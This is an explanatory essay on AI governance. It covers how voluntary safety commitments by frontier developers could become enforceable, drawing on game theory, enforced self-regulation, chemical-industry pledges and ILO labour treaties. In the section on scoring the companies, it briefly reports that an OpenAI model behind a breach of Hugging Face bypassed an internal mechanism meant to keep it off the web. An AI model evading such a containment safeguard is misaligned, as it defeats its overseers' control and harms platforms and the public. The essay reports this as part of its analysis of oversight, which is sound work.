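# How voluntary corporate commitments become enforceable rules for AI developers

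## What makes a promise enforceable

Frontier developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability. Over the past few years they have made public promises about safety, some jointly at the invitation of governments and others in their own documents. A typical promise might be, "We will test our models for dangerous capabilities before release." Such a promise is a voluntary commitment if no law required the company to make it and it specifies no penalty for breach. A duty is enforceable when someone outside the company can establish a breach and impose a consequence. Other industries have turned voluntary commitments into enforceable duties through treaties, statutes, courts, unions and contracts with buyers. How far the same routes can bind frontier developers is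 an open question.

Many developers have expanded their promises into a safety framework, a document that sets out which severe risks a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the same number for December. The frameworks deal mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, and models that act on their own. Many of the measures remain voluntary, although the European Union and California now refer to frameworks in binding rules, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out.

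### From one sentence to five questions

A developer can claim to have kept a vaguely worded promise by choosing the loosest reading of every word. Suppose it promises, "We will test our models for dangerous capabilities before release," then releases a model after two days of hurried checks, and a critic accuses it of breaking its word. "We" is unclear because one company may have trained the model while a subsidiary sells it and a third firm adapts it and markets it under another name. The promise doesn't specify which of them has to do the testing. "Test" and "dangerous" are even less clear. Two days of automated questions is a test, and so is a three-month attempt by outside biologists to get the model to explain how to make a weapon. "Release" could mean sale to the public, a preview for chosen customers, or first use by the company's own staff.

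Even a precisely worded promise is hard to enforce if outsiders cannot check whether the company kept it. They can see that a developer has released a model, but not what happened in the weeks before, unless the developer must keep records, an inspector can request them, or an employee who knows can safely speak. Someone other than the company must also rule on disputes. If the company itself decides whether it did enough before release, critics can only disagree. Even a ruling against the company changes little unless it leads to a fine, damages, a lost contract or an order to withdraw the model.

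An enforceable version might run as follows. Every company that trains a model above a stated size must complete a listed set of tests thirty days before anyone uses the model, and must file the results with an inspectorate. The inspectorate may demand the underlying records, a court settles disputes, and a company that skips a test pays a stated fine. Each addition answers one of five questions:

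1. Whom does the promise bind?
2. What exactly do they owe?
3. Who can detect a breach?
4. Who decides that there was one?
5. What follows?

The last three come close to a test of accountability that Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, takes from the political scientist Mark Bovens. The test requires that outsiders can observe the conduct, that a competent body can demand a justification, and that this body can impose consequences. Rost judged that the voluntary commitments of frontier developers met none of these conditions, and that the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical devices that use AI met all three, since the agency reviews devices before sale, keeps a public database of adverse events and can order recalls. These are one analyst's ratings, and they compare pledges a few years old with an agency that has had decades to build its powers,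 so they are better evidence about institutions than about the companies' good faith.

*Beyond Training* (2026), a study of controls on AI models in use, names reputation, contracts and bilateral pressure as the forces that would hold companies to rules they set together. It rates such self-regulation the weakest of the four scenarios it considers. Three of the measures it examines cannot work under self-regulation because they need a trusted outside party to certify that a company's statements are true.

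### Soft law and hard law

Lawyers use the term "soft law" for written norms that guide conduct without legally binding anyone. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) replaced the split between soft and hard law with three scales. Obligation measures how far a rule legally binds the actor. Precision measures how little room the wording leaves for interpretation. Delegation measures how much authority third parties, such as courts or agencies, have to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes about it. In hard law, all three are high, or at least obligation and delegation are.

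How binding a rule is, how precise it is, and how much authority it gives to third parties can vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to anyone outside the signatory states. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East-West accord on security and cooperation, was moderately precise and expressly not binding. American antitrust law forbids "conspiracies in restraint of trade", a phrase that could cover almost anything, but it is still hard law because courts have spent more than a century working out what the phrase means.

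The testing promise scores low on every scale. A sixty-page safety framework scores much better on precision, which can make it look like law, but its length doesn't raise its score on obligation or delegation. Abbott and colleagues observe that when no court or agency is responsible for applying a vague norm, the actors it is meant to govern usually interpret it themselves. They also list phrases that treaty drafters use to soften formally binding duties. Members of the International Monetary Fund must "endeavor" to adopt certain policies, and most arms control agreements let a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. "We aim to", "where appropriate" and a right to revise the document at any time weaken a corporate promise in the same way.

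A precise rule can restrain people less than a vague one. A motorist who normally drives at 50 miles an hour will slow down for a sign that reads "drive slowly" but not for a speed limit of 55. Similarly, a developer with a fixed list of tests may run only those and not look for other problems.

The three scales do not measure compliance. Abbott and colleagues left it out of their definition so that researchers could still ask whether harder law produces more of it. A rule can therefore sit at the hard end of every scale and go unenforced because nobody checks, so detection and consequences need separate questions.

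Rules that start out vague or voluntary sometimes become precise and binding. In 1985, states agreed on a binding but mostly general convention to protect the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol added precise duties two years later, and states subsequently adopted a procedure for dealing with non-compliance. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, sees a similar path in aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their associations before the US regulator built formal rules on them. He defends voluntary commitments because they show which practices work before a legislature writes them into law. But he also objects that aviation had decades to do this, and that AI developers may not give regulators that long. Until its commitments become binding, a company can withdraw from them whenever it likes.

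### Rules that a company writes and the state enforces

Legislators who write the testing rule themselves must choose between a rule too vague for prosecutors to prove a violation and one too detailed to suit every company. The criminologist John Braithwaite found the same choice in company accounting. Most countries required "true and fair" accounts, and a company on trial could easily find an eminent accountant to say that its accounts met that standard. But a single detailed code could not serve a backyard business, a bank and a multinational equally well.

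Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed a middle course between government regulation and voluntary self-regulation. The state compels each company to write rules for its own circumstances. After citizens' groups have had a chance to comment, an agency approves the rules or sends them back if they are too weak. The legislature sets minimum standards that every company must meet. The company then establishes its own inspection group, and government inspectors spend their time checking that this group is independent and tough. If management overrules the group, the group's director must report it to the agency or face criminal liability. Any breach of the company's own rules is punishable by law. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, explain that "enforced" means both that the state requires the firm to regulate itself and that the state can enforce the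 rules the firm wrote.

The case for the scheme is that a company's own inspectors can find out more than the government's. At one Australian drug plant Braithwaite visited, three inspectors from company headquarters came unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. An American drug executive told him that officers answered only the questions government inspectors asked, while the company's own inspectors could ask anyone anything. But Braithwaite argued that companies are not more willing to police themselves just because they are more capable of it, so the state has to back the arrangement.

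Much of this carries over to AI. Frontier developers know more about their models than any agency does, and a safety framework is already a rulebook a company has written for itself. But a purely voluntary framework lacks compulsion, approval and public penalties.

Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that company lawyers will go over a rulebook more closely than any civil servant and may slip in provisions whose effect the agency misses. Internal inspectors, they add, may put loyalty to the firm first. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports governance researcher Jonas Schuett's related concern that pausing development is so expensive that developers have a strong incentive to comply only on the surface. He therefore wants developers to have internal audit functions. The cost of approving separate rules for every firm, another standard objection, matters little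 when there are only about a dozen firms. The lawyers are a harder problem because an agency that must decide whether a rulebook is strict enough, for a technology its own staff are still learning, may have to rely on the developer for the knowledge it needs.

### What a penalty has to outweigh

A developer will compare what it would lose by keeping a rule with what it would lose by breaking it, no matter who wrote the rule. For example, two developers, A and B, might each be about to release a model and have to choose between testing it fully and cutting corners. The numbers represent what each developer gains in money and market position.

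| | B tests fully | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A gains 3, B gains 3 | A gains 1, B gains 4 |
| **A cuts corners** | A gains 4, B gains 1 | A gains 2, B gains 2 |

A does better by cutting corners whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B tests, and 2 instead of 1 if B cuts corners. The same holds for B, so both cut corners and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 if they had tested. A promise to test doesn't change these payoffs, so each still does better by cutting corners. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, and Wildeford argues that AI companies are in one.

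A penalty does change them, if it is large enough. Cutting corners pays 1 more whatever the rival does. Let *p* be the probability of detection, counting only cases in which a penalty actually follows, and let *F* be the size of the penalty. A developer that cares only about its average gain will test when

*p* × *F* > 1.

At a detection rate of 25%, the penalty must exceed 4, which is all the developer could earn if it alone cut corners. At 5%, it must exceed 20. If a statute caps the penalty at 2, the detection rate must exceed 50%, and if the cap is below 1, no amount of inspection is enough. The probability *p* is the chance that inspectors notice a breach multiplied by the chance that a court upholds the case, so if each is 50%, *p* is 25%.

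*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same inequality to Indian data protection law, with illustrative figures. Compliance costs a company 100 million rupees a year. A breach exposes it to a maximum fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion. At a 15% chance of being caught, the expected loss is 525 million, so the company complies, as it would at any probability above roughly 3%. The fine is ample in this example, so compliance depends on whether the regulator has the staff to find breaches. The calculation could be quite different for a frontier developer, because complying may delay it and let a rival get ahead, and the resulting loss could be far larger than the price of the tests.

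Raising the standard without raising the expected penalty can backfire. Braithwaite cites a proof by the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser that, as a standard becomes stricter and more expensive to meet, the firms that comply perform better but more firms choose to risk the penalty, so that beyond some point the overall result gets worse.

The two-developer example leaves out reputation. If exposure would also cost a developer 2 in lost customers, the fine would only have to exceed 2 at a 25% detection rate. But customers have to learn of the breach first, so the reputational penalty depends on detection, as a fine does. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) models media that investigate developers and advise users whether to adopt a product. The investigations cost money, and the advice is right only with a certain probability.

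It also treats the release as a single event, but developers face the same choice with every new model. Suppose each developer tests until the other cuts corners, then cuts corners from then on. A developer that cheats today gains 1 once and then loses 1 in every later round, when it gets 2 instead of 3. If the chance of each further round is above 50%, the expected loss exceeds the gain, so both can keep testing without a regulator, provided that each can see what the other did. A developer that expects the next model to decide the race lacks this reason not to cheat. Regulators can also use repetition. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) works through a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which penalties build up with each defection, so a light first sanction can still deter a player who looks ahead.

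In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants in a race of at least five rounds. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned more immediately, but it raised the risk of a setback at the finish. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference to behaviour, but participants chose unsafe development more often after their opponent had done so and when they were behind. The study's preregistered hypotheses were not supported, and these patterns come from exploratory analysis of individuals playing for small stakes, so they justify little more than caution about relying on the size of a penalty alone.

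Pledges may still be useful in such a race. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) modelled a race between developers mathematically and found that punishing all risk-taking could leave society worse off. Letting developers choose whether to make a binding pledge, and punishing only those who broke it, gave good results in every short-race scenario considered. That result depends on the punishment, which can come from other developers or from an institution.

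The table's largest omission is harm to the public, because it counts only what A and B gain. If an untested model did damage worth 10 to the public, a fine just above 4 would deter the developers at a 25% detection rate but would not cover the damage when deterrence failed. If A and B instead earned 3.5 each when both cut corners, they would have no dilemma and no reason to want a rule, and the public would be harmed however well the developers trusted each other.

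Enforcement therefore depends heavily on who can notice a breach and act on it. Older industries have institutions for this that a frontier developer may not face. Labour inspectors can enter a garment factory, and the brands that buy its clothes send auditors and can cancel orders. Its workers can see a locked fire exit and, where they have a union, complain about it. A shipping line must register each vessel with a state, satisfy surveyors and insurers, and call at foreign ports, where inspectors may board the ship and detain it. Its crews' working conditions fall under a treaty of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers make decisions together. A frontier developer can release a model over the internet without passing through a port where inspectors could stop it. Few of its staff belong to a union, some of its largest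 suppliers and customers are also its investors, and most of the people who know whether it ran a test work for it.

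## What AI developers have promised and how far they have kept it

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight voluntary commitments with President Joe Biden's White House. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to "red-team" their models (attack them to find flaws) and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model, and to reward outsiders who reported weaknesses. The remaining promises were to label AI-generated content, report publicly on what models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

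The July text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. The commitments therefore did not apply to a company's existing models, or to a new one that only matched the best on the market. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that in September the White House changed the comparison to each signatory's own most advanced model. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* found that the companies said they would release model weights "only when intended" but did not say how they would decide. Meta was letting people download some of its most advanced models and most of the others were not, and the phrase fitted both policies.

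At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, led by the United Kingdom and South Korea, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Zhipu of China, and the large American developers. According to the text reposted in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, the signatories promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set themselves.

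The Seoul text leaves companies room on timing and method. Signatories will assess risks "as appropriate, before and during training". *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) tries to turn that phrase into a list of specific disclosures, such as the location of the computing clusters and the number of weeks that evaluators will have. A company's approach "may evolve", provided that it explains the change publicly. The text did set a clear deadline of February 2025 for publishing safety frameworks. Twenty organisations had signed, by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's count, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found only twelve published frameworks in December 2025. On those figures, at least eight signatories were ten months late, and the commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline.

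### The 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page document at the White House. It goes by two names, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", the latter using the term that Trump prefers to artificial intelligence. The signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, gives the fullest account of its four points:

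1. Each developer sets up internal controls that track what its models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check whether they meet safety requirements, and block them from launching cyberattacks.
2. A dedicated team runs those controls.
3. An independent external auditor assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the team, reads the auditor's reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

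Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch at which the others agreed on the text. Zuckerberg had drafted it after talking to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at a state dinner the week before, according to press reports collected by Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Huang and administration officials helped to shape it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before. This may be because one of the companies to be bound wrote the first draft.

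Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the administration announced no means of enforcing it. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation that the president continues to oppose. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" in time.

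The September document had no dates. On 3 December the six companies agreed on some dates with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates. The last column of the table below shows what an outsider could check.

| Deadline | Commitment | Could an outsider tell? |
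|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company describes the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Only if the company or the auditor says so |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Only if the company publishes them |
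| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent board members that will check whether the company has complied | Hardly, since a company that tried and failed has still kept its word |

The first of the five questions is whom the accord binds, and it binds only the six companies it names. Developers that did not sign, including newcomers, have no obligations under it.

The companies' obligations have been clearer since December because they include a deadline of 31 December for hiring an auditor. The companies then have until the end of January to adopt the minimum standards they will be audited against. Each company's standards are internal, so an auditor could truthfully report that a developer had met all of them even if they were low. The companies have no deadline for completing the audits. They have agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards, and could draw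 on a framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025 with input from several AI companies.

The auditor and the internal team are the people placed to detect a breach, and they report to the company's own board. Trump doubted that outsiders could do much, telling reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." The board committee is also the only body the accord names to judge compliance, so the answer to the fourth question is the same as for a private promise. The task force can ask questions and embarrass a company, which is more than anyone could do under the 2023 commitments, but its power to do so depends on the president's interest. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the new deadlines binding but reports that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company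 that misses them.

LaCasse's main subject is the newest pledge, the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026. King Charles III had invited developers and others to Dumfries House in Scotland two months earlier, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that holds conferences on relations with the United States, drafted the text. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. The ten principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", under human control, and developed with care for fairness, human dignity and the environment. LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone. They are also much less precise than the White House accord, which makes breaches harder to prove. An inspector could show that a company had no auditor but would struggle to show that it had been imprudent.

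### Scoring the companies

Wang and colleagues checked how far the 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments had kept them. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the text. For the promise to "empower" trust and safety teams, for instance, they asked whether the company identifies such a team and whether its documents show that the team has adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. Much of the disagreement came from the vagueness of the commitments.

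The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after most of the others, scored lowest, with 13%. Every company had reported on its models' capabilities, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. Wang and colleagues could credit only Google and Inflection with empowering their trust and safety teams.

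The highest score, 92% for labelling AI-generated audio and images, is partly a result of the method, since half of the companies made no models that produce such content and so could hardly fail. The eight that did averaged 84%, still the highest for any commitment. Security of model weights scored lowest, at 17%, with eleven companies on zero. Some of those zeros may be unfair, since a company that describes its defences in detail helps attackers. But each security indicator was publicly met by at least one company, so companies could safely disclose some of their measures. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws averaged 34%. Secrecy is a weak justification for low scores there, because outsiders have to know about a reward for it to encourage reports.

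The scores are weak evidence of whether the pledges changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to act on the pledges before the scoring, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better from the start. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, also scored much higher than the rest (74% against 41%). These are the largest developers, with the most staff to write documents and the most reason to expect scrutiny. To isolate the effect of signing, a researcher would need to know what each company was doing before it signed, and the White House never asked for that information.

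In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, assessed how much the twelve published frameworks promise compared with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on 65 weighted criteria ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the frameworks were weak even by the industry's own standards.

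The median company scored 20% on governance, against 75% for the best practice on offer, the widest gap in any area. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. No company scored above 25% for stating how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for the most serious steps, including a pause in development, and several measured a model's risk against models that competitors had already released. If every developer does that, each can lower its standards because another has. The 2026 accord addresses some of these gaps by asking for an auditor and a board committee, but it lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable.

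The 18% and 53% figures do not show that companies do more than they promise, because they measure different things. The 18% is a score for documents against a demanding outside standard, while the 53% is a score for published evidence against promises that were often easy to meet. A broader assessment also produced low grades. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven developers on 33 indicators of their conduct, and the highest grade was Anthropic's C+.

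All of these exercises depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. In the study of the White House commitments, a company may have scored zero because it did nothing or because it did the work without disclosing it. Scores can also be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other behaviour conflicted with them. They credited Meta with protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

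OpenAI scored highest on the 2023 commitments, but later events there show what such scoring misses. In August 2026 the company disclosed that a model behind a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web. The *New York Times* then reported, from company emails, that staff concerns about security had gone unheeded months earlier and that executives had pressed for faster testing, as Duball recounts. Researchers could not have learned from published reports that the testing was hurried, and the public found out only through a breach and a leak. The scoring covers an earlier period, so the two findings don't contradict each other, but a high score for one round of red-teaming is not evidence that the next will be thorough.

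### Anthropic's promise to pause

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by withdrawing it. In September 2023, Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the strength of the company's safeguards to the capabilities of its models. Anthropic pledged that if its safeguards fell behind, it would pause training more powerful models until they caught up. In February 2026, the company replaced the policy with a third version that no longer contained that pledge.

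The new version separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It adds a public roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of the company's models, with outside review in some circumstances. According to *Time*, Anthropic would still consider delaying development if it believed both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The old version had no condition about the state of the competition.

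Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that commitments by one company alone made little sense while competitors kept advancing quickly. Anthropic argued that if the more careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the strongest models. It also said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and that governments had not followed with rules of their own, as it had hoped. The strongest safeguards, such as security against state-backed thieves, might also be more than any single company could achieve, it said.

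Critics took the revision as proof that companies keep voluntary pledges only until doing so becomes expensive. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, was less accusatory. He took the revision as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing risk were falling behind the models, and he worried that without a fixed threshold the danger could grow in small steps, none of which would raise alarm.

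Anthropic and its critics agree on more than it seems. The company's main reason for the revision is the prisoner's dilemma described in the previous section, in which one developer's promise does not change what the others gain by going ahead. Whether or not Anthropic acted in good faith, the pledge failed when keeping it would have required the greatest sacrifice, and nobody outside the company had a say. Anthropic explained the change publicly, as the Seoul text requires of signatories that change their approach. The revision is harder to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks the company cannot contain, but a breach would be difficult to prove because each company sets its own thresholds.

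Anyone who checks a company's conduct only against its current policy will miss a change of this kind. Before Anthropic's revision, SaferAI's researchers had found that some developers had weakened their frameworks or made them less specific without a clear justification. They recommend a log of changes, with reasons, which would at least help outsiders tell whether a developer was correcting its framework or weakening its commitments.

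### The chemical industry's experience

AI pledges are only a few years old, but other industries have longer records with voluntary commitments. In December 1984 a leak of poisonous gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry had very low public standing and feared strict new laws. Canadian producers started a programme called Responsible Care, which the American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted in the late 1980s. Members had to accept principles and detailed codes on matters such as pollution prevention and plant safety, but they assessed their own progress. For years the programme required no outside audit, and the association did not expel members that fell behind.

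*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, worked. American law requires plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public register. King and Lenox weighted those releases by toxicity, compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business, and followed members and non-members over several years. Companies with worse pollution records for their sector were more likely to join. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates they improved more slowly. This is probably because membership gave dirty firms some of the clean firms' good reputation, and no one could take it away.

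That result has held up for pollution. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) compared members' plants with statistically similar non-member plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that the programme raised toxic air pollution by about 16%. But a companion study by the same researchers found that it cut accidents at members' plants by well over half. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while most of the harm from air pollution falls on other people. If that explains the difference, a pledge without sanctions can help companies do what already serves their interests but does little when the harm falls on outsiders.

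Outside audits seem to help. ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management, and facilities must pass a third-party audit to be certified. In *Covenants with Weak Swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied some three thousand American facilities and found that those that joined reduced their emissions more than they otherwise would have. The "weak sword" is an audit alone; a stronger programme would also publish the results, and the strongest would also punish those who fail. The American chemical association made outside certification compulsory for its members in the 2000s.

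None of this evidence comes from a controlled experiment. Firms choose whether to join, and statistical methods only partly correct for that. ISO 14001 also differs from Responsible Care in more than its audits, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much of the improvement the audits caused. King and Lenox did not observe a pledge decaying either, because Responsible Care members never outperformed non-members. The most important difference from AI may be that all of these researchers had data from a public register of toxic releases, to which the law required both members and non-members to report. Researchers who study AI pledges have only what the signatories publish about themselves.

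By this measure, the 2026 accord improves on the 2023 commitments because it adds an auditor, which gives it at least a weak means of enforcement. But the developers choose and pay the auditors, and none of the accord's public terms requires the findings to be released. A dangerous model, like a polluting plant, may mostly harm people who are neither the developer's employees nor its customers.

### The case for pledges, and the reply

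Defenders of self-regulation can point first to its speed. The accord went from a dinner conversation to a signed text in about a week, and the companies had agreed on deadlines about two months later. Congress, by contrast, was at an impasse. Johnson said the legislative proposals of an earlier House task force had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology, and that consensus was "elusive". A statute that names particular tests could also become obsolete before it took effect.

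The second advantage of voluntary commitments is flexibility. Companies can try different ways of meeting them, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and can aim for something other than the lowest legal risk. They can also use one approach in every country where they operate. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the accord as balancing regulation with the freedom needed to innovate, including in safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but acknowledged that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Zuckerberg similarly told reporters that it was "a start".

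Developers also sometimes restrain themselves when no law requires it. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model". A sceptic could reply that the company had strong reasons to look careful so soon after the Hugging Face breach. But a pledge may have effects that outside scoring would miss if it gives cautious people inside a company something to cite in arguments with their colleagues.

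The usual reply is that pledges are quick but need backing. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will work only with binding enforcement or federal oversight. According to Rugaber and colleagues, Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, goes further and holds that only liability, regulation and a change in the race itself can reduce the risks, because developers make the unsafe decisions and the public suffers the consequences.

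The argument that pledges help to find workable rules is the best of the three, but the record supports it least. Regulators can learn from a trial only if they can see the results. Three years after the first White House commitments, nobody could say which had changed what a company did, because no one had asked the companies to report. Wang and colleagues propose that each signatory publish a report six months after signing, stating what it has done on every commitment and what it would have done anyway. The auditors due by 31 December could supply much of that information for the 2026 accord. Unless the companies publish the findings, Congress will have little to copy into law except the promise to hire auditors.

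## How labour treaties reach companies

More than a century ago, governments faced a version of the problem that AI developers face now. A country that banned child labour or shortened the working day raised its manufacturers' costs, and manufacturers in countries without such laws could undersell them. Every country might prefer that all of them keep decent standards, but each could gain by lowering its own. This is the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, with states as the players. The preamble to the 1919 constitution of the International Labour Organization (ILO) recognises the problem, calling any nation's failure to adopt "humane conditions of labour" an obstacle to other nations that want to improve theirs.

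The ILO's main tool is the convention, a treaty on a single subject such as forced labour or night work. The organisation has 187 member states and has adopted more than 190 conventions. A convention binds only the states that ratify it, and it reaches a company only when one of those states applies it in national law and enforces that law. Bueno and Landau (2026), in *Enforcing Workers’ Rights against State and Corporate Actors in International Law*, stress that the ILO's enforcement procedures target only states, not companies.

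### From a conference hall to a coffee farm

The Minimum Age Convention of 1973 requires states to set a minimum age for work, normally no lower than 15. Like other conventions, it had to go through several stages before it could affect anyone's work.

The Governing Body, the ILO's executive council, starts the process by putting a subject on the agenda of the International Labour Conference, held every year in Geneva. ILO staff consult governments, employers' associations and unions, then draft a text based on their replies. The Conference negotiates the text, usually over two annual sessions. Each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, and all three groups can propose amendments. The ILO's *The role of technology in shaping treaty-making practice* describes how delegates see each change on screen in English, French and Spanish as they debate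 it. Delegates vote individually, so a union delegate can vote against her own government. Adoption requires two-thirds of the votes.

The ILO calls this sharing of decisions tripartism. It gives employers a say in rules they will later have to follow, much as Zuckerberg had a say in the White House accord. But employers hold only a quarter of the votes, so they cannot pass a text alone.

Every member government must put a new convention before the authority that could make it law, usually the legislature, even if the government voted against it. The deadline is one year after the vote, or eighteen months in exceptional cases. Governments don't have to ratify the convention, and many never do. Others take years to do so. Guatemala ratified the Minimum Age Convention in 1990, seventeen years after the Conference adopted it. A convention normally takes effect in a country one year after ratification.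 In some legal systems judges can then apply it directly, while in others the legislature must first pass a statute.

The last stage is inspection. Under the Labour Inspection Convention of 1947, inspectors must be free to enter a workplace without notice at any hour, and national law must provide adequate penalties. The ILO's rule of thumb is one inspector for every 10,000 workers in rich industrial countries and one for every 40,000 in the poorest, but many states have fewer inspectors than that.

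Van Thiel (2025), in *Fundamental labour standards and the shift from international to transnational labour law*, describes how the British television reporter Antony Barnett visited seven Guatemalan coffee farms linked to Starbucks and five linked to Nespresso in 2020, and found children under 14 working on all of them. They worked about eight hours a day, six days a week, for less than the minimum wage. By then the convention had bound Guatemala for almost thirty years. The government had always submitted its reports, though sometimes late, and the ILO's experts had replied with criticisms or questions almost every time.

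The Guatemalan case is not unusual. The child labour conventions are among the ILO's most widely ratified, yet van Thiel reports that the absolute number of violations has risen in recent years. She warns that the figures are rough, since many violations go unregistered and some reports turn out to be wrong. Even so, the number of ratifications is a poor guide to conditions at work.

### How the ILO supervises states

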